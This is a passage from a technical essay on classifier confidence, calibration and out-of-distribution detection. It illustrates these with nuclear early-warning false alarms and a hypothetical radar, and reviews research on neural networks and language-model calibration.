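The American figure cannot be confirmed. It can be traced back only to 2015, when Wright gave it without a source in an article for the alarm's 55th anniversary. Accounts written closer to the event, such as the top-secret 1975 history by Wainstein and colleagues and Time's profile of Brainerd Holmes, do not contain it. Nor does Time's *Actuals*, a review of a television programme that re-created the alarm during Kennedy's presidency. The review mentions more than a hundred objects on the screens and computers that showed no point of origin for them. A drama would probably have used such a striking number, so its absence from the review counts slightly against it.

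Someone may later have converted the alarm level into a percentage. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* says the alarm reached level five, which it explains as meaning that a missile was almost certain. This source is weak, and it makes the same mistake about Cheyenne Mountain as McManus.

Another possible origin is Ray's figure of 99% for the planned chance that a site with both search and tracking radars would detect a missile raid, or P(alarm | attack). The certainty of an attack after an alarm is P(attack | alarm), which can be far lower when attacks are rare. Thule did not yet have its tracking radar, which was meant partly to reduce false alarms.

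It is also unclear how much of the alarm came to Colorado directly from a computer. NORAD's historical summary for early 1961 dates fully automatic operation at Thule to 31 January, almost four months after the moon alarm. At the same stage, staff at the Alaskan site read warnings off their computer and sent them by voice or teletype, and others entered them into NORAD's display by hand. If Thule worked this way too, McManus's story of a computer that sent NORAD thousands of warnings is harder to believe.

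### Petrov's highest grade

The evidence for 1983 is better, but it comes from one man's memory some thirty years later. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability "highest" and that the computers' message changed from "launch" to "missile strike" as the number of reported missiles grew. He said a target had to pass "28 or 29 security levels", and he doubted that anything could pass them all in those circumstances. *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (Shuster, 2017) quotes a 2015 interview in which he again spoke of the "highest degree of certainty". In both interviews, Petrov put his own odds at 50-50 but gave no percentage for the computer.

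In a rule-based system, a grade like this may only count the checks that a target has passed. It may also measure how severe the reported attack would be, as the change from "launch" to "missile strike" seems to have done, since five missiles would be worse than one. To turn the grade into a probability, engineers would have to collect past reports with that grade and count how many were real. No American attack had ever taken place, so there were no true reports to count. By observing American test launches, engineers would have learned how often a real launch gets the highest grade, but not how often a report with that grade is real.

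### Twenty-eight checks of one signal

Suppose that there are 28 checks and that each lets through half of all false targets. If the checks make their errors independently, a false target passes all of them with probability

(1/2)^28 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 4 times in a billion. If they all read the same infrared signal, a false target that resembles a missile in that signal can pass every one. At the extreme, the same half of the false targets passes each check, and the chance of passing all 28 is one half.

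Even a little sharing among the checks makes the first calculation badly wrong. Suppose one false target in a hundred imitates a missile so well that each check passes it 99% of the time. Suppose also that each check passes slightly under half of the other false targets, so that it still passes half overall. An imitation then passes all 28 checks about 75% of the time. About 1 in 130 of all false targets now gets through, two million times as many as before.

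Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because each check still performs exactly as specified on its own, and any two pass the same false target 25.2% of the time instead of 25%. Engineers would need well over 100,000 false targets to distinguish those rates reliably.

Designers also have a reason to make each check lenient. If 28 independent checks must together accept 95% of real missiles, each must accept 99.8%. A long list of checks may therefore consist of rules that almost anything resembling a missile will satisfy. Petrov did not describe his system's checks in these interviews, so it is unknown how much they overlapped. But a computer that works only on images from one telescope gets brightness, duration and position from the same source. If sunlight on the same bank of cloud caused all five reported launches, they were not independent evidence either.

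Two American false alarms that began inside computers show why independent evidence matters. According to the National Security Archive, test software put a simulated Soviet attack on NORAD's live display in November 1979. The same attack appeared at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon's command centre, but this did not confirm it because all three displays had the same source. In June 1980, a faulty chip replaced zeros with twos in routine messages about the number of missiles launched, and bomber crews started their engines. Commanders called off further action because the warning sensors showed nothing. The sensors were a useful check because they came before the chip in the chain, so it could not affect them.

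Petrov had something similar in the report of a group of satellite radar operators, who told him they had registered no missiles. According to the BBC, they were only a support service, and the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer readouts. The protocol therefore gave the least weight to the operators' report, which was the evidence most likely to be independent.

### What softmax does with raw scores

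A trained network can reach a high confidence by another route, which does not require the input to resemble anything in its training data. It begins with the softmax formula, in which the raw scores z₁ to z_K give category k the share

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K)).

With two categories, the winning share depends only on the difference d between the scores and equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Scores of 2 and 0 give 88%. Scores of 10 and 0 give 99.995%, and so do scores of −50 and −60. A network might produce scores that low for something that fits neither category, but softmax discards how low they were, because the shares have to add up to one.

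A hypothetical fruit scale sorts fruit into apples and pears using one measurement, redness. A typical apple has a redness of 1 and a typical pear −1. After training, the apple score minus the pear score equals twice the redness, which gives a typical apple a confidence of 88%. A tomato with a redness of 5 gets a score difference of 10, so the scale labels it an apple with 99.995% confidence, more than it gives any ordinary apple. The rule is reasonable for the training fruit, because redder fruit was more likely to be an apple. But the training examples contained nothing very red that wasn't an apple, and the score difference keeps growing with redness beyond the range of those examples.

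### Far from the training data

*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that the tomato problem affects a large family of networks. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on a positive input and otherwise outputs zero. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, so a network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores are z = Vx + a, where V is a table of slopes and a is a list of constants.

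Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it outwards along a straight line. Because the number of regions is finite, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, every score is a straight-line function of α. The gap between the score with the largest slope and the others grows without limit, so that category's softmax share approaches 100%.

For example, suppose the scores in the last region are 0.3α + 4 for "apple" and 0.1α + 6 for "pear". At α = 1, the network outputs "pear" with 86% confidence. At α = 10, the scores are equal and the confidence is 50%. At α = 60, the network outputs "apple" with 99.995% confidence. So confidence may well fall at first as an input becomes less familiar, and rise again only farther out.

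The theorem holds in almost every direction, provided no two categories have identical slopes in a region. More importantly, the input must be able to grow without limit, and the theorem gives no distance at which the high confidence begins. The pixels of a photograph have a maximum brightness, so the theorem alone is not enough to predict what a network trained on cats and dogs will do with a picture of an aeroplane. Many newer networks also rescale their internal values to a standard size just before computing the scores, which stops the scores from growing indefinitely, but they can still be large enough to give 99.995% confidence.

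Radar power fits the theorem's assumptions better than photographs do, because it varies enormously. A ReLU network given raw power would have to extrapolate a long way to classify an echo as strong as the moon's. Engineers could reduce the problem by supplying the power in decibels, because a 16,000-fold increase in power adds only 42 decibels.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise images and on versions of those images altered to raise the confidence. This helped on many unfamiliar images, but it cannot prevent high confidence very far from the training data, because the theorem applies to the retrained networks too. The units in a radial basis function network, by contrast, respond only to inputs near stored points. When an input is far from all of these points, the class scores become equal and the confidence drops to its minimum.

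### When confidence falls

Experiments have also found ordinary networks becoming less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight data sets with different kinds of shift. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs often moved towards the constant answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, that answer is a probability of 50% for each.

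One explanation is that unfamiliar inputs tend to activate the network's learned features more weakly. The signals passing through the layers become smaller, so the constants added at each layer determine more of the output. This is compatible with the theorem about ReLU networks, because multiplying an input by a thousand strengthens its features, whereas replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a circuit board may leave most of the features for ears and fur inactive.

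The same explanation suggests that an unfamiliar picture should still produce high confidence if it contains a strong feature of one category, such as a texture like fur. The misclassified aeroplane that Li and colleagues describe would be such an exception. Many detection methods start from the confidence score, so lower average confidence on unfamiliar inputs is useful to their designers, but any particular unfamiliar input may still score high.

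### Measuring calibration

Let c be the confidence that a classifier attaches to its answer ŷ, and let y be the right answer. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(y = ŷ | confidence = c) = c

for every value of c. Of the answers it gives at 90%, for example, 90% are right. To estimate how far a real classifier is from this, researchers commonly sort its answers into bins by confidence and calculate the *expected calibration error*,

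ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total, and the other two terms are averages within the bin. Suppose that a classifier gives 60 answers at 95% and gets 48 of them right, then gives 40 at 70% and gets 28 right. The first bin has an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 15 points, and the second has no gap. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points.

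A classifier can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If a shop has equal numbers of apples and pears, a classifier that labels every fruit "apple" with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The average can also hide overconfidence on a rare subpopulation. If russet apples are 1% of the inputs, and the classifier is 99% confident on all of them but gets half wrong, they change the overall calibration error by at most about half a percentage point.

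When inputs belong to none of a classifier's categories, every answer is wrong, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. With K categories, the highest softmax probability is always at least 1/K. A scale with two categories, neither of them mangoes, therefore has a calibration error of at least 50 percentage points on mangoes, however its makers train it, unless they add another answer or let it decline to answer.

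Guo, Pleiss and colleagues drew attention to overconfidence on familiar data in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a 110-layer network on a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, tested it on new images from the same collection, and measured a calibration error of 16.5%. A five-layer network of a much older design made more mistakes on these photographs but was better calibrated. One cause of overconfidence is the training loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, increasing the correct class's lead in score from 5 to 10 cuts this loss from 0.0067 to 0.00005 without changing the answer, so a network that already classifies its training examples correctly can keep reducing the loss by inflating its scores.

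A simple repair called *temperature scaling* divides all the scores by one number, T, which engineers choose using examples held back from training. With T = 2, a score difference of 10 becomes 5, and the confidence falls from 99.995% to 99.3%. The order of the categories stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error to 1.3%. It does not protect against scores that grow without limit, because a very large difference divided by T is still very large.

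In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested such repairs after a shift. They compared several methods on images with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other damage, and on text and advertising data. Accuracy and calibration generally both got worse as the shift increased. Temperature scaling did well on familiar data but much less well on damaged images, as one would expect, since T was chosen using examples without that damage. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks, a method called an *ensemble*, performed best overall under shift.

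### Image classifiers after 2019

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that some of the most accurate recent image classifiers were also among the best calibrated, and that their calibration deteriorated less under distribution shift. Model size and the amount of training data did not fully explain the difference, so they considered architecture a major factor.

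Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that large image models such as ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT tended to be underconfident on familiar images. This raised their calibration errors on those images, but they were better calibrated under distribution shift. Corrections such as temperature scaling fixed the underconfidence on familiar images but became less reliable as the shift grew, and sometimes made calibration worse.

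A simple example suggests why all of these findings could occur together. Suppose that a shift lowers accuracy from 90% to 75% but lowers confidence by only 5 points. A network that was calibrated at 90% ends up 10 points overconfident. One that started with 80% confidence ends up at 75%, which matches its accuracy. Correcting its underconfidence before the shift would have left it 10 points overconfident too. If this is the main reason, the large models' good results under shift may be partly due to their initial underconfidence, and a more severe shift would make them overconfident.

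*Where Are We with Calibration Under Dataset Shift in Image Classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) also found that methods which improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data. The study covered eight classification tasks from several fields of imaging, with natural shifts rather than artificial damage. Classifiers adapted from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of the adapted classifiers did best. Repairs were also more robust when engineers tuned them with a few images unrelated to the task, because those images provide some examples for which high confidence is wrong.

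### Language models and models that read images

A language model can express confidence through the softmax probability it assigns to each possible next token, or by writing a sentence such as "I am 90% sure". The written figure is itself generated text, so it can differ from the softmax probabilities.

Training on large amounts of text tends to calibrate the softmax shares. If an answer is right with probability p and the model gives it a share q, the expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. Later training for helpful behaviour can undo this calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a calibration error of 0.7% for the base model on a set of multiple-choice questions and 7.4% after post-training.

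*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) partly attributes hallucination to the way developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth, on average, a tenth of a point more than declining. OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of its models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%, so it would rank below o4-mini on accuracy alone.

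In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) changed the reward instead. Their models had to state a confidence q with each answer, and lost (1 − q)² points if the answer was right and q² if it was wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.4 points on average if it always states 100%, and 0.24 if it always states 60%. Compared with training that rewarded only correct answers, this penalty lowered the calibration error on one set of questions from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. It also improved calibration on question sets outside the training data.

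Longer reasoning has had mixed effects on calibration. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with counterparts that answer more directly, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. But *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often stated confidences above 85% even for wrong answers, and that more extensive reasoning made them more overconfident. Both findings can be true, because a model can be better calibrated than its counterpart and still be too confident.

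For language models, the closest equivalent of the mango is a question without a right answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 data sets with questions that were unanswerable, rested on false premises or left out necessary information. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Additional training for reasoning made models 24% less likely, on average, to decline when they should have, although it usually makes them more accurate on questions that do have answers.

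*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the most dramatic figures. Most of the models tested at its release answered less than a tenth of its very difficult academic questions correctly, with calibration errors above 70%. The models were probably overconfident, but by less than these figures suggest, because the organisers had kept only questions that leading models failed to answer correctly. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on a tenth of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and a test made up of only those wrong answers would show 90% confidence and no accuracy.

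*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports clear miscalibration in the written confidence of models that take both pictures and text, across four types of task. Models that could work with the image while reasoning were better calibrated. The numbers in these studies describe systems from 2023 to 2025, and laboratories have since released newer ones.

### Shared signals and extrapolated scores

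The false target in the example of 28 checks gets a high grade because it resembles a missile in the one signal that all the checks use. An extrapolated score, by contrast, can be high for an input that resembles nothing in the training data, if the input lies far enough on one side of the boundary between categories. Hand-built rules can extrapolate too. For instance, a plain detection threshold accepts an echo however strong it is. An upper limit on brightness would stop a hand-built rule from accepting a signal much brighter than any rocket, but would still let through a reflection of about the right brightness.

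The two errors need different fixes. A shared signal requires a measurement from another source, as in June 1980, because further checks on the same signal would miss the same things. Engineers can sometimes fix an extrapolated score without a new sensor, by limiting the classifier's scores or by training it on examples for which it should decline to answer.

Averaging the predictions of several classifiers can expose an unfamiliar input if the classifiers disagree, but not if they all make the same mistake. Suppose five networks classify a tomato, and three label it "apple" and two "pear", each with 99% confidence. Their average confidence in "apple" is about 60%, which shows that something is wrong. But if all five learned from the same photographs that red fruit is apples, they will all label the tomato "apple" with 99% confidence, and the average will also be 99%.

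## Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add a separate check that rejects inputs unlike those they built the classifier for. Most such checks compute a score that is higher for more familiar inputs, and reject any input that scores below a threshold. Unfamiliar inputs are seldom available in advance, so engineers usually set the threshold using familiar ones, often so that 95% of them pass. This puts no limit on how many unfamiliar inputs also pass. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports that between 60% and 96% of unfamiliar inputs passed on OpenOOD, a standard collection of image tests.

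The methods differ in how they compute the score. This comparison uses a hypothetical radar that, like those at Thule, sends out 27 identical pulses a second. A ReLU network classifies each echo as a missile or a meteor trail, using only its displayed distance, direction and strength. The network's training examples include no echoes from the moon.

### Scores from the network's output

The simplest score is the largest softmax share,

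s(x) = max_k p_k,

which measures how strongly the network favours one category over the others. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested it on images, text and speech. One of their networks had trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Its average confidence on pictures of unrelated scenes was 72%, but the AUROC was still 0.95, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and the familiar photographs usually scored higher. Similarly, a network for handwritten digits was 91% confident on average about random noise and still reached 0.90. But a network that labelled parts of speech in newspaper articles reached only 0.61 on blog posts, which are closer to them in style.

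Softmax uses only the differences between the raw scores z₁ to z_K. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also depends on their level, the negative of a quantity called the *energy*:

s(x) = −E(x) = ln(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

The negative energy is always slightly above the largest raw score, so it measures how strongly the input activates the best-matching category. Suppose an ordinary missile echo gets raw scores of 8 for "missile" and 2 for "meteor trail", and a faint moon echo gets 5 and −1. The softmax confidence is 99.8% for both, but the negative energies are 8.0 and 5.0, so a threshold of 6 would reject the moon echo. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

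They also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 against six collections of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the energy score accepted 33% of the unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 51% for softmax. AUROC improved only from 0.909 to 0.919 on average, and it fell on two of the six collections.

A strong moon echo could look more familiar than a missile on both the confidence and energy scores. If the network extrapolates from echo strength and gives the moon echo raw scores of 13 and 1, its confidence is 99.999% and its negative energy is 13. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because the training loss depends only on differences between raw scores. Adding the same amount to all of them changes the energy but not the loss. The energy score's success on photographs is therefore an empirical finding that may not carry over to other kinds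 of data.

### Distance from the known categories

The layer before the raw scores turns each input into a list of numbers, its *features* f(x). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. They averaged the features in each category to get its centre μ_c, then calculated a covariance table Σ, which records how much the features vary around the centres and how they vary together. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest centre:

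s(x) = −min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Statisticians call this the *Mahalanobis distance*. If the features vary independently, it amounts to counting how many standard deviations the input is from the centre in each feature, squaring these numbers and adding them up.

Lee and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data. At a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images, the softmax score rejected 32% of the house numbers and the basic distance score rejected 55%. Combining distances from several layers and slightly altering each image before measuring it raised the distance score's rejection rate to 96%. Earlier layers often separated the unfamiliar images better than the last layer.

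Suppose that displayed distance is one of the imaginary radar's features, and that missiles average 3,000 km with a standard deviation of 1,000 km. A moon echo at 1,330 km is 1.7 standard deviations from that average. About one missile in ten is at least that far from it, so the check passes the moon. Adding approach speed as a feature separates the moon from missiles, but the check still doesn't flag it. If missiles average 5 km a second with a standard deviation of 1 km a second, the moon, at 0.1 km a second, is 4.9 standard deviations away. But meteor trails hardly move either, so the moon is close to the centre of that category and passes the check again. The network would call it a meteor trail, which would prevent a false alarm only because the classifier happened to have a harmless category nearby.

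### Density models

A *density model* learns from familiar examples, without using their categories, how probable different inputs are. The check scores each input as s(x) = ln p(x) and rejects inputs with low scores. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that such scores alone could not identify the training set or inputs like it. Models trained on CIFAR-10 could give higher densities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs.

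The units of measurement can determine whether a density model rates an input as normal. Suppose the noise power in each of 1,000 radar range cells follows an exponential distribution with mean N. The density is highest when every cell reads zero, so a perfect density model would rate a dead receiver as more normal than any working one. If the engineers record power in decibels instead, the density peaks at a reading of N in every cell, and the dead receiver has a density of zero, so the model would rate it as less normal than any working one.

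Li and colleagues explain the underlying problem with Bayes' rule. The probability that an input is out-of-distribution depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar source) / p(x),

which is the same in any units. A density model supplies only the denominator. In one of their examples, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual. Simply treating larger values as more unusual gives 0.92. That ordering matches a density model centred far below zero, which would describe the familiar inputs terribly.

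The same conflict appeared in a real network. The researchers fitted a density model to the network's features for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. As they made the model cruder, it got steadily worse at describing familiar images but better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

### Training on sample outliers

Another approach is to give the network examples of what it should not recognise. In *outlier exposure*, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, training minimises

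average of −ln p_y over familiar examples + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k over outliers,

where y is the right category and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is smallest when all K categories get equal shares, so the network learns to be unsure about outliers. The check can then use the softmax score as before.

"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" reports that training a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from a huge collection of web images raised its AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978 on other kinds of unfamiliar image. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the share of familiar images wrongly rejected fell from 35% to 9.5%. A network for house numbers, trained with only ordinary photographs as outliers, also detected emojis. But when the outliers were noisy copies of images, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected other unfamiliar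 images no better than before.

Li and colleagues repeated the method with a different set of outliers. The method improved detection of most new categories, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories whose appearance had changed. A network trained to give low-confidence predictions for unusual images may also give them for unusual images of a familiar category, such as cats.

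They also tested adding an "unseen" category. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "unseen" category because they resemble cups, but it didn't put hamsters and mice there, which are closer to porcupines.

Engineers could use moon echoes as outliers for the imaginary radar, but only after someone had thought of the moon, and by then they could also add a moon gate. Outlier exposure also wouldn't help with echoes that match a missile's in every measurement the network receives. If a reading is equally common among missiles and moon outliers, and λ is 0.5, the loss is smallest when the network assigns 83% confidence to "missile". The network would assign that confidence to both, so it would be less confident about real missiles and still unable to distinguish the moon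 from them.

### What the radar would have to measure

All of these scores depend only on x, so two inputs with the same x get the same score. If moon echoes had the same displayed distances, directions and strengths as missile echoes, every method would have an AUROC of 0.5. The table compares the measurements that might separate the two kinds of echo.

| Measurement | Missile | Meteor trail | Moon |
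|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed distance | up to 4,800 km | roughly 600 to 900 km | any distance on the display |
| Approach speed | several km a second, less across the beam | about 0.1 km a second or less | under 0.2 km a second |
| Time between the two fans | about a minute | fades before reaching the second fan | 20 minutes or more |
| True delay of the echo | up to 32 milliseconds | about 4 to 6 milliseconds | 2.56 seconds |

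Echo strength is less useful for distinguishing the moon from a missile than it seems. An echo from the moon displayed at a distance of 1,330 km would be at most as strong as one from an object at that distance with a radar cross-section of about 94 square metres. That is large for a warhead, but a big rocket stage seen from the side can have a cross-section of that size.

Only the last two rows separate the moon from both known categories. A distance-based check could easily detect an object that took 20 minutes to pass between the fans, if the check had access to that time. A check that used the network's internal features might not, because a network that can separate missiles from meteor trails by speed alone may make little use of the time. The true delay would work even better, but the radar would have to mark its pulses to measure it.

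### Features learned for another purpose

Li and colleagues' argument centers on this possible loss of useful information. Training a classifier produces features that separate its known categories from one another. A softmax check tests whether the network is unsure which category fits, and a distance check tests whether the features are unusual. Li and colleagues say these methods answer the wrong question because neither tests whether the input came from a different source.

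In one experiment, researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 until it classified 95% of test images correctly, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had only needed to tell cats from vehicles, and fur and legs, which dogs also have, are enough for that.

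The example favours their argument because it uses only three categories and a new one very similar to a cat. But even when new inputs are very different in meaning from the training categories, that doesn't always make them easy to detect. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled many dogs "truck" with about the same confidence as it labelled real trucks.

The more general test used four networks trained on ImageNet. For each collection of unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the network's features and on labels marking each image as familiar or unfamiliar. A real detector does not have these labels. The oracle still misclassified some images in the harder collections, and Li and colleagues treat its error as a minimum for any method that uses those features. This minimum is approximate, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences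 that a linear one misses, and it does not apply to methods that use earlier layers, which Lee and colleagues found helpful.

Irrelevant features were a second source of error. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the most informative combinations of features, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But combinations that improved detection on one collection of images made it worse on others.

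Irrelevant features can hide a large difference. Suppose an input is 4.9 standard deviations from the centre in one feature, which happens by chance to about one familiar input in a million. A check on that feature alone would reject it. If the check instead adds up the squared distances for 100 independent features, and the input is ordinary in the other 99, a threshold that passes 95% of familiar inputs catches it only about 44% of the time.

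Larger networks reduce these errors but do not eliminate them. On ImageNet-OOD, a collection chosen to contain new categories, a medium-sized network using the softmax score missed 77% of unfamiliar images at the usual 95% threshold. The largest network tested, which had trained on images from across the internet, missed 56% with the softmax score and 45% with the largest raw score. Even the oracle had an error above 5% with that network's features.

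Ensembles have a different weakness. They express uncertainty about which trained network is right, and this uncertainty shrinks as the networks are trained on more familiar data. In the limit, the networks make the same predictions for all inputs, including those from categories absent from their training data. Li and colleagues found that a related statistical method also got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as familiar training data increased.

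Their argument rules out a general guarantee, but a score that measures something other than familiarity can still be useful if it is usually lower for unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it often is. Engineers need to know how reliably the score drops for the unfamiliar inputs their classifier will meet, but they usually have examples only of other inputs.

### Mistakes that a perfect detector would miss

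In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety check should aim to reject wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs, because not every wrong answer comes from an unfamiliar input. They simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by using the known source of every image, and applied it to two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. The sets included images from new categories, images with changes such as blur, and images deliberately altered to cause errors.

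For new categories, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's mistakes in most cases, all of them ordinary errors on familiar images. It never discarded a right answer, because a network cannot correctly label an image from a category it lacks. On the other sets, it missed a larger share of the mistakes and also discarded many correct answers. In one example, brightening the photographs lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard four right answers for every wrong one.

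The 7% depends heavily on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the test. Suppose a classifier gets 94% of familiar inputs right and is tested on equal numbers of familiar inputs and inputs from new categories, all of which it gets wrong. A perfect OOD detector catches 100 of every 106 mistakes. If only one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the same detector catches about one mistake in 61, because nearly all the mistakes are on familiar inputs.

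A detector of unfamiliar inputs might have missed the false alarm that sunlight caused in 1983, because the reflection may have been a rare input from within the distribution.

Guérin and colleagues recommend judging a check by how many of the network's wrong answers it rejects. They also suggest fitting the check only to training examples that the network classifies correctly. For one simple method, this raised the share of mistakes detected from 75% to 77%, with little change in the share of rejections that were justified.

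### What familiar examples can and cannot teach

It might seem that a better algorithm, with enough familiar data, could eventually solve the detection problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, prove that this depends on which unfamiliar inputs are possible. They call the problem *learnable* if some algorithm A, given n familiar examples S, satisfies

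E[R(A(S)) − min R(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows,

for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. Here R is the average loss from mistakes, and the minimum is over all the rules h that the algorithm may choose. The same ε(n) has to work for all the combinations.

If familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, the problem is not learnable in general. Suppose that 10% of the imaginary radar's missile echoes have displayed distances near 1,330 km. In one possible world there is no moon. In a second, half of all echoes come from the moon and appear near 1,330 km. The familiar training examples are the same in both worlds, so the algorithm produces the same rule in both. A rule that accepts echoes near 1,330 km has an error rate of 50% in the world with a moon, where rejecting them would give 5%. A rule that rejects them has an error rate of 10% in the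 moonless world, where accepting them would give zero. Training on more missile echoes would not solve the problem, because they contain no information about whether there is a moon.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, learning to tell them apart is not always possible. Fang and colleagues prove that for fully connected networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, this case is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital sensor meets that condition, but this helps little in practice because a reading of 100 numbers with 256 levels each has about 10²⁴¹ possible values.

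They also identify more favourable conditions, such as having only finitely many possible familiar distributions, all compatible in a precise sense with the available rules. Their theory supports detecting images that differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style, which fits the better experimental results for far-OOD inputs. They conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

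*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that some of the negative results come from requiring one rate of learning for all cases. Several of the problems that are impossible under that requirement become learnable if the number of examples needed can vary from case to case. But an engineer who doesn't know which case applies still wouldn't know how many examples are enough.

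A system can also collect unfamiliar inputs during use, so that it doesn't have to rely on familiar data alone. Vishwakarma and colleagues propose that experts label every rejected input and a random sample of the accepted ones, and that the system then adjust its threshold to let through at most 5% of unfamiliar inputs. For 95% certainty, their guarantee holds only after the experts have found about 880 unfamiliar inputs, and it assumes that inputs are independent and come from a distribution that does not change. One moonrise might supply 880 radar echoes, but they would be nearly identical and would reveal little about the next unfamiliar source.

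### An attack as an unfamiliar input

No warning sensor has ever observed a nuclear missile attack. Engineers have recordings of test flights and space launches, and they can simulate attacks. If a network is trained on these simulations, a real attack will differ from its training data wherever the simulations are wrong. A system that treats unfamiliar inputs as false alarms might therefore reject a real attack.

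Whether a check for unfamiliar inputs would reject a real attack depends partly on where engineers put it. Suppose 300 missiles approach at once and each resembles a test flight. A check on individual tracks, with a threshold that passes 95% of familiar ones, would pass about 285 of them. A check on the whole scene might reject the attack, because no scene in the training data contained more than a few missiles. But the whole-scene check would also help against a flood of false tracks, and removing it would lose that protection.

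An attacker can also deliberately attack in an unfamiliar way. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union developed an orbital weapon that could approach North America from the south, while the BMEWS radars faced north. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance, and it could make this problem worse if it similarly lowers a network's confidence in missiles that fly in unusual ways.

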